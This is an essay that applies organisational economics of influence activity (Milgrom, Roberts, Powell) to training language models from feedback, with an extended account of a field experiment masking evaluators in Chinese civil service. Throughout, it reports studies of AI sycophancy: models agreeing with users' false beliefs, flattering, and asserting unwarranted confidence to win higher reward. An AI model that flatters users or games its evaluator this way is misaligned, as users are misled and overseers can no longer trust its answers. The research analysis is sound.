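# Organizational Remedies for Influence Activity, Applied to Training AI from Feedback

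## Influence activity in organizations and in feedback training

Influence activity is effort to sway an evaluator's decision in one's own favour instead of doing the work being evaluated. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why organizations bind themselves with rules and keep interested parties away from decisions. AI developers face a related problem. They train models on scores for the models' answers, and anything that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer.

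For example, an employee who hopes for promotion spends working hours on courses and certificates because her managers will look at qualifications, and her current work suffers. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts describe this polishing of credentials in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's collection *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990).

A language model can do something similar by agreeing with a user's wrong sum. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed Google's Flan-PaLM models 2,500 false additions, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked for their opinion. When the user gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch and agree too.

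Both the employee and the model produce something that may please or impress the person judging without improving the work. The parallel is incomplete because Google had tuned Flan-PaLM on examples of instructions and answers, not on ratings, so no rater had rewarded it for agreeing. The experiment demonstrates the behaviour but does not identify its cause.

The behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It persisted after the models of 2023. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models from seven families agreed with a user's simple statement of a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Agreeing with a user who is right, however, is not a fault. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model answers 6, *Sycophancy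 Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts that as genuine agreement, and it labels praise for the question separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reserves the term "sycophancy" for inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

### What influence costs an organization

Milgrom and Roberts came to influence activity through an old puzzle about why separate firms exist. If central managers could intervene only where intervention helps, one giant firm could do everything that many small firms do, and more. Part of Milgrom and Roberts' answer is that managers' authority to intervene gives everyone below them a reason to lobby for interventions in their own favor. This problem arises even when managers are honest and intelligent, so it is distinct from corruption and plain meddling.

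Milgrom and Roberts define influence costs as the losses that arise when members of an organization try to sway its decisions for private benefit, when they succeed, and when the organization acts to control these attempts. Diverted effort is the most visible part. Besides the candidate with her certificates, they list employees who withhold or distort information, managers who avoid risky but profitable investments because a failure would hurt their careers, and people who waste time working out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them.

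Influence activity also leads to worse decisions. A decision maker who understands everybody's motives can sometimes correct for slanted reports, but often the motives are unclear or the information is too complicated. The chapter's example is the United States Congress, which depends on the military for information about military spending and cannot separate real concern for national security from personal ambition and rivalry between the services.

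The countermeasures also cause losses. A firm that restricts communication makes some bad decisions because it did not use information it had. A firm that changes its promotion rules to discourage lobbying will sometimes put a less qualified person in a key post. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs, so an organization that has eliminated all lobbying may still have large influence costs. Managers also cannot simply decide to ignore lobbying, because they will want to use any relevant information it brings them.

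### The organizational remedies

Milgrom (1988), *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, proposes limiting discretion, the evaluator's freedom to decide case by case what counts and how much. Employment contracts usually don't compensate workers for what happens after they join, and changing jobs is costly, so workers care a great deal about a manager's later decisions. Milgrom recommends replacing discretion with rules above all where a decision matters a lot to the people it affects but little to the organization, such as who gets which of two similar offices. A rule in such cases removes the reason to lobby and loses the firm almost nothing.

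In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) assume that only people with a personal stake in a decision have direct access to the information it requires. Their remedies include limiting access to decision makers and limiting participation in decisions. In *Inside Organizations*, Gibbons (2009) describes the access remedy more generally as making the communication channel less effective, for instance by adding noise to the signal that reaches the decision maker.

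An organization can also change its decision criteria to favour people who do productive work well. If a firm promotes people based on their current output, employees who want promotion have a reason to do their current jobs well, even if credentials would better predict performance in the next job.

An organization can also reduce how much people stand to gain or lose from a decision. Milgrom and Roberts point to the Japanese firms of the time, which combined lifetime employment for key decision makers, small pay differences within an age group and promotion largely by seniority. Employees had little to gain by swaying a decision, so the firms could involve them extensively in making it. The remedies are therefore partly substitutes, because an organization can listen to more people when they have less at stake.

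Milgrom and Roberts show that, in their model, an efficiently designed organization always changes its participation policies and decision criteria before it uses direct financial incentives for productive effort. Narrow pay differences are consistent with this order because they reduce what an employee can win from a decision, whereas incentive payments reward the effort the firm wants. How far the result applies elsewhere depends on how well the model fits.

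### How feedback training works

A developer builds a chat model in stages. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on selected pairs of instructions and good answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes these two stages, followed by training on preferences, as the standard sequence.

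1. The developer takes a prompt, usually a request that a user wrote or might have written.
2. The model produces two or more answers. It draws each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
3. A rater, meaning a person who scores or compares answers, reads them and picks the better one.
4. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number r. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted choices fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Equal numbers mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time.
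5. The developer adjusts the original model so that its answers earn high numbers, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how much drift costs. Without the penalty the model could wander into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

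The last step can turn a small preference among raters into a large one in the model. If optimization runs to completion, the odds of answer A against answer B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Leaving out the ties, the agreeable answer won at odds of about 1.43 to 1. Suppose a reward model learned only that preference. Training would then multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.43 if β were 1, and by about 35 if β were 0.1.

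This calculation uses a deliberately simple case. Real reward models respond to many other features, and training usually stops well before the optimum. The lean toward agreement also varies with the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a gap between "more agreeable" and "less agreeable" of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. Rewarding agreement carries some risk even when it is warranted, since the model may learn to agree more generally.

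Variants of the procedure change who or what judges the model's answers. Direct preference optimization trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. A developer can also have another language model score the answers (a model judge) or have a program compute the score, for example by running tests on code (a verifiable reward). Here, "evaluator" means whatever produces the score that training uses, in any of these variants.

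### Who plays which part

In the comparison with a firm, the trained model corresponds to the employee, and the rater or reward model corresponds to the manager who evaluates her. The developer is the organization, which writes the raters' instructions, decides what the evaluator sees and sets β. The user, whom the answer may or may not persuade, has no exact counterpart in the promotion example. A closer match would be a client who both takes a consultant's advice and fills in the consultant's appraisal.

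Sometimes the user is also the evaluator. Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, collects votes from real users. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment collected comparisons from annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such differences in protocol lead people to judge in different roles, which could partly explain why raters favor agreement more in some datasets than in others.

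Some remedies carry over to feedback training more easily than others. A developer can limit discretion by using a program to check the answer, or by fixing a rubric (a list of criteria and weights) before anyone sees the answer. The developer can limit access by withholding some information from the evaluator, and can try to change the criteria by building a reward in which agreement counts for less.

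Indifference is harder to apply to training because a model learns from differences in reward. An employee who gains nothing from a decision still draws her salary and does her work, but if every sampled answer earns the same score, the model gets no information about which one was better. The ordering of the remedies also loses some of its meaning. A firm can use one standard for promotion and another for pay, whereas in training a single score serves both purposes, so a bonus for candour or a deduction for flattery is another change in the criteria.

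### Two channels of influence

A model's answer can sway an evaluator by echoing the user's framing, meaning the signs in a prompt of what the user believes, wants to hear or is invested in. Examples include the professor's endorsement of a false sum and a person's mention of being upset. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models tuned for warmth had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals on ordinary test questions. The difference grew to 12.1 points when the user expressed emotion along with a false belief.

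The other channel is self-assertion, a statement in an answer about its own correctness, quality or certainty. For example, an answer might end with an assurance that every step has been checked twice. A rater with ten minutes and no expertise in the subject may take the assurance as evidence, though a wrong answer can include it as easily as a right one. The employee with her certificates is closer to this case than to the flatterer, since she too makes claims about herself to the evaluator.

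Echoing and self-assertion need different treatment. Echoing depends on the user's view being in the prompt, so a developer can detect it by removing that view and seeing what changes. When Wei and colleagues left out the professor's opinion, all but the smallest model got nearly every sum right. Self-assertion needs no cue from the user, so this test would not detect it. A developer has to edit the answer before the evaluator reads it or use an evaluator that gives self-assertions no weight.

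### Where the comparison is loose

An employee who polishes her credentials does so knowingly, but a model can learn to agree with users without intending to persuade anyone. If some of the answers it happens to produce agree with the user and score higher than the others, training makes answers like them more likely. This process doesn't require the model to have a goal or a representation of the evaluator. The reward is a number that determines how the developer's software changes the model's parameters, rather than a wage paid to the model.

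A model also has no working hours to waste, so diverted effort matters less than it does in the account of firms. It is limited to things like longer answers and training that is spent on tone instead of substance. Most of the harm comes from worse decisions, where the evaluator scores the wrong answer higher and training then repeats the mistake at scale, and from the information that the countermeasures discard.

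Economists' models of a principal who delegates work to an agent require caution because their conclusions often depend closely on assumptions about what the agent can do and what the principal can observe. A result for one setting may not hold in another. The models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, and very few include a principal who reasons less well than the agent, as raters do when they judge answers they could not have written themselves.

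The most serious difficulty is that sycophancy may mostly arise before preference training. Yang and colleagues measured it at each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three different tests. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when OLMo 3 went from siding with the user's opinion 81.8% of the time to 93.5%.

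Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, find that two behaviours arise at different stages of training. They ran 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and measured how far a claim in the prompt changed the probability of each answer. Every base model, fresh from pre-training, already shifted towards such claims, and shifted further when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. When a user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, but every later version dropped them more often than its base did.

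The two studies conflict on how models respond to objections, since the base models Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers more often than the fine-tuned ones did. The difference in methods probably explains much of this. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. They had a model grade the free-form replies, and had to filter out many of the base models' replies because they were incoherent. Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters directly, which seems safer for models that haven't been trained to hold a conversation. However, the later versions they tested include models with only supervised fine-tuning, so their result does not show that ratings in particular are the cause.

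The analogy with influence activity therefore covers only the part of sycophancy that an evaluator's scores reward or fail to correct. If a model is already sycophantic after pre-training, its developer can still decide whether further training rewards sycophancy, much as a firm whose recruits already habitually flatter their superiors can still decide whether flattery gets anyone promoted.

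## How much influence a reward invites: two formal models

How much flattery a language model learns depends on how much its evaluator rewards flattery. An economist built a formal model of this effect for managers who lobby each other, and three computer scientists built one for language models trained on ratings. The formulas are similar, but the two models differ in where the harm occurs.

### Lobbying between managers

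Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, considers two managers who are both affected by the same decisions. In his example of a marketing campaign, the manager who supplies the inputs wants to stress durability, while the manager who makes the final product wants to stress novelty. The campaign's success depends on what consumers prefer, and either manager can slant the evidence of those preferences by rewording focus-group questions. Powell's model has two decisions, but one is enough to show how influence works. Suppose the product manager decides and the input manager lobbies her.

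- What consumers really want is a number s, which neither manager can see. Both regard values near zero as the most likely.
- The focus group yields a signal equal to s, plus the lobbying manager's influence x, plus random noise. He chooses x before the result comes in, knowing no more about s than she does, and she cannot observe x.
- Influence costs him x²/2. The cost rises ever faster because he gives up his least useful work first.
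- For any s, the two managers' ideal decisions lie a distance D apart. The lobbying manager loses a/2 times the squared distance between the actual decision and his ideal, so a measures his stakes.

The deciding manager chooses what she likes best given her estimate of s. She estimates s by taking the signal, subtracting the influence she expects, and multiplying the result by w = p / (p + q), where p is 1 divided by the variance of the noise and q is 1 divided by the variance of s. She therefore relies more on the signal when it is precise and when she knew little about s beforehand. If the noise and s have equal variance, w is one half.

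For the lobbying manager, an extra unit of influence moves the decision by w. On average the decision lies D away from his ideal, and at that distance each unit of movement towards it saves him a × D. The extra unit is therefore worth a × D × w to him, and it costs him x. He stops where the two are equal:

x = a × D × w

Influence equals stakes times disagreement times the weight on the signal. Powell proves that the model has no other equilibrium.

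Suppose the stakes are 2, the disagreement is 3 and the weight is one half. The lobbying manager then exerts 3 units of influence at a cost of 4.5. The deciding manager can work this out, so she subtracts 3 from the signal and makes the same decision she would have made without any lobbying, and he gains nothing in return for the cost.

He would still do worse by stopping. She would go on subtracting 3, so the decision would land 1.5 further from his ideal, and his expected loss would rise by 11.25, far more than the 4.5 he would save. Trusting him wouldn't solve the problem either, because if she expected no influence, his best choice would be 2 units. Discounting gives him no reason to stop, because it lowers every signal by the same amount, and an extra unit of influence still moves the decision by w. Discounting also pushes the decision further from his ideal, which makes each unit worth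 more to him.

In this model lobbying wastes effort but doesn't make decisions worse, because Powell assumes that influence shifts the signal without making it noisier. Milgrom and Roberts had in mind cases like military spending, where the decision maker cannot recover the underlying information from what she hears. Powell also leaves out a possible benefit of lobbying, which is that a manager may have to do real research to be persuasive. He notes that including this benefit could produce more than one equilibrium. A decision maker who expects heavy lobbying also expects a well-researched signal, so she relies on it, which makes the lobbying worthwhile.

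Powell matches common management practices to the terms of the formula. Weak financial incentives for managers reduce the stakes, and a narrow strategy on which managers agree reduces disagreement. Closed doors and outside consultants both reduce the weight on the signal, the consultants by supplying independent information. Because the terms multiply, reducing any one to zero ends the influence, though a manager who hears nothing has to rely on what she already knew. The formula also implies that influence is greatest where the signal is most useful, because a manager gives the most weight to a precise signal on a subject she knows little about.

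### Optimizing a language model against a score

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training from ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the idealized case where optimization runs to completion. In that case, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(t × r), where r is the answer's reward and t is the optimization strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The penalty for drifting from the starting model has weight 1/t, so a smaller penalty means stronger optimization.

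Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Their central theorem gives the change in how often the model agrees:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(t × r)) / Z

Z is the average of the weight e^(t × r) over the starting model's answers, and the covariance is over the same answers. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, meaning that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones.

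For example, suppose that 40% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, and that agreement adds one unit of reward, all else equal. At strength 1, each agreeing answer has weight e, about 2.72, and each correcting answer has weight 1. The share of agreeing answers becomes (0.4 × 2.72) / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or about 64%. At strength 2, the weight is e², about 7.39, and the share is about 83%. The theorem gives the same result. At strength 1, the covariance is about 0.41 and Z is about 1.69, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.24, the rise from 40% to 64%.

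The change also depends on where the model starts. With the same extra unit of reward, the formula gives these shares of agreeing answers:

| Starting model | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

If a model gives accurate answers whatever the user believes, training has little agreement with the user to amplify. It has more to amplify in base models that already lean towards claims in the prompt, such as those Yao and colleagues found.

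The average gap in reward determines whether agreement rises or falls only when optimization is weak. Under strong optimization, rare answers with very high rewards count for more. Suppose that every agreeing answer earns 1, while correcting answers earn 0 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5%. If 40% of answers agree at the start, agreement rises to 48% at strength 1 but falls to 19% at strength 2, because the few corrections that earn 3 come to dominate. A few agreeing answers with extreme rewards could have the opposite effect. A developer who measures only average rewards may therefore wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

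Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, where the model produces N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example with one extra unit of reward for agreement, an agreeing answer is selected unless all N answers are corrections. The chance of agreement is therefore 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64% for two answers and 87% for four. A biased reward can thus do harm without any further training of the language model.

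### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Optimization amplifies a preference for agreement that the reward already contains. To find where the preference comes from, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him, because only these pairs can make the reward for agreement differ from the reward for correction.

When a reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is then the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs. The extra unit of reward in the example corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer about 73% of the time. If raters were indifferent, the gap would be zero and weak optimization would leave the rate of agreement roughly unchanged.

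Whether the reward leans towards agreement or correction depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, not on how often that answer wins. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nineteen out of twenty mixed pairs, but reject it 99.99% of the time in the twentieth. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward leans towards correction. Real reward models fit their data imperfectly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the raters' bias still determines the direction if it is large enough compared with the fitting error.

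Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false belief. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or the rater may share the belief. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and do not test it.

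In the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the bias toward agreement seems to depend heavily on the raters and the topic. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. A modest average for a whole dataset can therefore hide a strong bias in the cases where the user needs to be corrected.

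Sycophancy may come from reward models as well as from raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models for five biases (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy) and found that the models leaned towards these features and matched human preferences poorly. Shapira and colleagues read their own analysis as evidence that sycophancy reflects raters' preferences and is not a failure of reward modelling, but their theory cannot capture errors of this kind because it assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preference.

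### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions to which they had added user pressure, either a suggested wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" after the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They scored all the answers with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

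On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward than the correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. On most prompts the correcting answers received the higher reward, so the theory predicts that weak optimization would make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The figure is rough. The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in tone or length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for this. Some prompts also contain no real error. In one, the user guesses that the model's favourite colour is blue.

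They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, then applied best-of-N selection to a separate model's answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Because they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and select the answers, the test partly checks that model's consistency with itself. But it also shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions.

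All three reward models are small, and one belongs to an older generation. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking at the time, and found that sycophancy persists in current reward models. Sycophancy was also among the biases that a simple correction to the model's internal activity could not remove. Neither study covers the private reward models that large developers use.

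### Expected flattery and a fixed reward

In the example with a constant extra reward for agreement, training raises the log-odds of agreement by the optimization strength times the extra reward. This is close to Powell's formula. The extra reward corresponds to the weight on the signal, since it measures how much the evaluator responds to influence. Optimization strength corresponds to the stakes, and the penalty for drift corresponds to the cost of effort. Disagreement has no separate counterpart because the trained model doesn't need a preferred outcome of its own. As in Powell's model, influence disappears if either factor is zero, but with zero optimization strength the model learns nothing.

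The main difference is that Powell's deciding manager knows her colleague slants the evidence and corrects for it, so her decisions stay sound and only his effort is wasted. In the training procedure, the reward model stays fixed while the language model changes, so agreement can grow from 40% of answers to 83% and still earn the same extra unit of reward. A fixed reward model discounts flattery only if its training data contained enough cases in which raters marked flattery down.

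The manager's method of correction wouldn't help a reward model. She subtracts the same amount from every signal, and subtracting a constant from every answer's reward has no effect on training, which depends only on differences between answers. The evaluator has to mark down the agreeing answer relative to the correcting one. The manager can't make a similar adjustment because she never sees how much influence went into a particular signal. A developer can read both the prompt and the answer, and so could subtract a penalty for agreement, as Shapira and colleagues propose.

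Telling the evaluator to disapprove of flattery may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers under the guidance of Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The paper then fitted a reward to these comparisons by giving each item in a rubric a weight. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although someone who had read only the constitution would have expected it to be negative.

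Reward models can also favor confident wording even when the answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of wrong answers, and all five reward models tended to score the same answers higher without the hedge. A manager who knew that every candidate had a reason to sound certain would learn to give that certainty little weight.

### Whether an evaluator can commit to ignoring influence

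If discounting doesn't deter influence, an organization might simply announce that it will ignore all attempts, or punish them. Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle, assume that organizations do so wherever they can. They argue that often they cannot, because the promise is not credible. The argument has five premises:

1. Decision makers depend on information from people whom the decision affects.
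2. These people act first, and by the time the information arrives they can no longer undo what they did.
3. At that point, using the information serves the organization, so the decision maker will want to use it.
4. The people affected foresee this and try to influence the information, whatever she has announced.
5. She cannot bind herself in advance, because no contract covers every case and she keeps the authority to intervene.

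A firm's promise to promote its most productive worker can fail because, when the post falls vacant, the work is already done and the firm does better by promoting whoever has the best qualifications. Workers expect this and spend their time building qualifications.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives a formal version, in which a designer decides how heavily to rely on data that people can manipulate. Under the best rule, the designer relies on the data less than one who could not commit to a rule would, but once the data are in, the designer would gain by relying on them more. Powell's formula helps explain this. If the deciding manager could bind herself to a weight slightly below w, her estimate would be only slightly worse, because w minimizes her error. Her colleague's influence would fall in proportion to the weight, so the two of them together would be better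 off.

Commitment is therefore valuable where an organization can achieve it. *Investment and information acquisition* (Migrow and Severinov, 2020) models an agent who neglects productive investment to gather material for persuading the principal. The waste shrinks if the principal commits to a decision rule. Powell assumes that his managers can commit to a closed door, but he admits that both would prefer to open it at the last minute. He lists ways managers bind themselves in practice, such as overfilling their schedules, giving decisions to people who follow rules strictly, or deciding before the information arrives.

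AI training satisfies only some of these premises. Developers do depend on ratings that a model's answers can sway. But a reward function is code, or a network with fixed parameters, and a developer can settle it before a run begins. Nobody has to resist making exceptions during the run, so the fifth premise fails. The fourth usually fails too, because training responds to the rewards that the model's answers receive and doesn't require a forecast of what the developer will do later. If the function gives no credit for flattery, training doesn't reinforce it, and the developer doesn't need to convince anyone in advance.

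Between runs, developers have as much discretion as any manager. They inspect the trained model, find faults and change the reward. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's published account of sycophancy in GPT-4o, in which the company attributed the problem to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals. Fein and colleagues describe developers who curated their data so that newer reward models would stop favouring long answers. Several of these models now err in the opposite direction and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

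*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) offers a way to think about the two timescales. It studies decision makers who classify people, and people who change their behaviour to get a better classification. How often each side updates determines which side leads and which adapts. Within a run, the reward stays fixed while the model updates many times, so the developer leads. Between runs, the developer also reacts to what the last model learned. In the simple cases the paper examined, letting the people lead sometimes left both sides better off, so a developer who reacts isn't necessarily making a mistake.

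Revising a reward also does less harm than breaking a promise in a firm. Employees remember that the last promotion went to the candidate with the certificates, but a new model trained from the same base has no memory of past rewards. The developer can therefore correct a reward without encouraging the next model to lobby for further corrections. This advantage shrinks if the new run starts from the previous model or learns from comparisons of that model's answers, because habits the old reward encouraged then carry over.

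The third premise, that the decision maker will want to use the information afterwards, still applies to the developer. User ratings contain information about quality as well as a taste for agreement. A developer who has excluded them from the reward will see what the model lost and may put them back for the next run, which would also restore the incentive to agree.

Influence can also enter through the choice of model to release. Suppose a developer trains several models with different rewards and releases the one that users rate highest. This is best-of-N selection among whole models, and if users give higher ratings to models that agree with them, it favours the reward that most encouraged agreement. To prevent this, the developer would have to decide how to choose among the finished models before seeing the ratings, as well as fixing each reward in advance.

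## Rules against discretion: evidence from organizations

Committing to decisions in advance protects an organization from lobbying but deprives it of information, and formal models cannot show which effect is larger in practice. Economists have tested four remedies in the field: hiding the evaluator's identity from the person evaluated, following a test score instead of a manager's judgment, excluding people with a stake in a decision from making it, and withholding facts from the evaluator. Only the study of hidden evaluators was designed to measure influence activity. The others mainly concern bias and poor judgment.

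### Why rigid practices go with poor performance

Simple comparisons between firms seem to count against rules. Powell discusses a 2007 survey in which Bloom and Van Reenen scored manufacturing plants from 1 to 5 on eighteen management practices, including how they promote people and whether they keep looking for improvements. Firms with low scores had lower sales and profits, grew more slowly and were more likely to go out of business. Powell counts closed-door policies among the "bad" practices.

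If rigid practices harm firms, their survival is puzzling. Powell explains it by selection. Firms adopt rigid practices where influence activity would otherwise be worst, and the disagreements that invite this activity also hurt performance directly, so these firms may perform poorly even if the practices don't harm them.

His model shows how this works. Take two firms like the one in the marketing example, where every manager has stakes of 2 and the consumer preference and the noise in the signal both have a variance of 1. In the harmonious firm the managers' ideal decisions lie 1 apart, and in the divided firm they lie 3 apart. Each firm has three kinds of loss:

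- **Disagreement:** the lobbying manager never gets his ideal decision. This costs 1 in the harmonious firm and 9 in the divided firm.
- **Uncertainty:** nobody knows exactly what consumers want. This costs the two managers 1 if the door is open, and 2 if it is closed and she decides without the signal.
- **Influence:** by Powell's formula, lobbying through an open door costs 0.5 in the harmonious firm and 4.5 in the divided firm. A closed door removes this cost.

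The total losses are:

| Firm | Open door | Closed door |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | 2.5 | 3 |
| Divided | 14.5 | 11 |

The harmonious firm does best with its door open, and loses 2.5. The divided firm does best with its door closed, and loses 11; opening the door would raise its loss to 14.5. An observer who compared only the two firms' current losses might wrongly advise the divided firm to open its door. The loss from influence grows with the square of the disagreement, while the value of the signal stays the same, so with these numbers a firm should close its door once the disagreement exceeds about 1.4.

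Powell offers selection as a partial explanation but does not test it on data. The explanation also assumes that firms choose their practices well. He accepts that outside advice could help where managers don't know about better practices or make mistakes. The survey data cannot distinguish between these accounts because both predict the same correlation. A better test would change the practice within the same organization.

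### Hiding the evaluator's identity

De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with all 3,785 junior civil servants employed by two Chinese provinces under a national graduate programme, and reported it in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. These graduates work in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most want a permanent post, and about 40% get one. Each has two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader. Both assign her work, but only one evaluates her.

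The researchers chose one supervisor at random as each graduate's evaluator. They told two thirds of the graduates at the start of the year who it was (the revealed scheme) and told the other third that the choice would be made at the end of the year (the masked scheme). Nine months later, they asked both of each graduate's supervisors to score her work from 1 to 7. They did not tell the supervisors in either scheme who the evaluator was.

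Masking leaves the evaluator free to decide what counts as good work, but it reduces what an employee can expect to gain by pleasing one person. Suppose an hour of ordinary work raises the score each of two supervisors would give her by 0.7, while an hour spent pleasing one of them raises his score by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged. If she knows which supervisor will evaluate her, she gains more by pleasing him. If she doesn't know and both are equally likely, an hour spent pleasing one raises her expected score by only 0.5, so she does better to work.

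In the revealed scheme, being chosen as the evaluator raised the score a supervisor gave, relative to the other supervisor's, by 0.31 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. The evaluators were chosen at random, so they had no reason to think better of the employee from the start. In the masked scheme, the estimated difference was −0.10 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the two schemes did not differ reliably on a cruder measure, how often one supervisor gave a strictly higher score than the other.

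Some evaluators learned their role before scoring, which might have made them more generous or more attentive. But about 65% of supervisors in the revealed scheme said they learned their role only after scoring, and the gap was almost the same whether or not they had known beforehand.

Masking also improved employees' work. The researchers asked each employee's office colleagues for anonymous scores, which had no bearing on her promotion. Colleagues scored employees in the masked scheme 0.22 points higher on the seven-point scale, about the same as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Supervisors who weren't evaluators also gave scores about 0.22 points higher, while evaluators' scores barely changed. Under masking, an evaluator gets more ordinary work from the employee but less special attention, and the two roughly cancel out.

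The pay results are consistent with this. Employees in the masked scheme earned 2.3% more, and because basic pay is fixed, the difference came from bonuses for things like attendance and overtime. Nurses earned 6.2% more, the equivalent of nearly six extra night shifts a month, but there were only 193 of them and the estimate is rough.

Employees who did not know their evaluator also got better scores from colleagues and higher bonuses. Flattering both supervisors could have raised the supervisors' scores without any improvement in work, but it would not explain these other gains. Masking also had a similar effect when the researchers compared masked employees only with those in the revealed scheme who had drawn the supervisor they preferred. The effect therefore does not seem to come from discouragement among employees who drew a supervisor they had hoped to avoid.

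Much of the influence that the researchers could document was work aimed at the evaluator. Employees in the revealed scheme reported that more of their tasks came from him, were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and improved more in the areas he valued. The evidence for flattery and personal favours is indirect. About 15% of all employees called their relationship with supervisors the hardest part of the job, and masked employees were 3 percentage points less likely to do so. Colleagues also seem to have noticed signs of influence. *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary of the experiment, reports that colleagues in the revealed scheme picked the evaluator 57% of the time when guessing which supervisor would be more positive, although the researchers had not told them who he was.

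The 2020 working paper, *Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, finds that masking had a larger effect on employees who avoided risk, measured by whether they preferred a certain 400 yuan to a 50% chance of 2,000. The effect was also larger where the two supervisors assigned similar amounts of work and knew the employee's performance about equally well. The evidence that it was larger where they agreed on which parts of the job mattered most is only suggestive. The 2023 article leaves these comparisons out of its main text, so they deserve less weight than the main results.

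They do fit the logic of the remedy. Masking redirects effort towards work that both supervisors can see and appreciate, so such work has to exist. The published article adds that masking may not improve performance if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organization can identify him and commit to using him.

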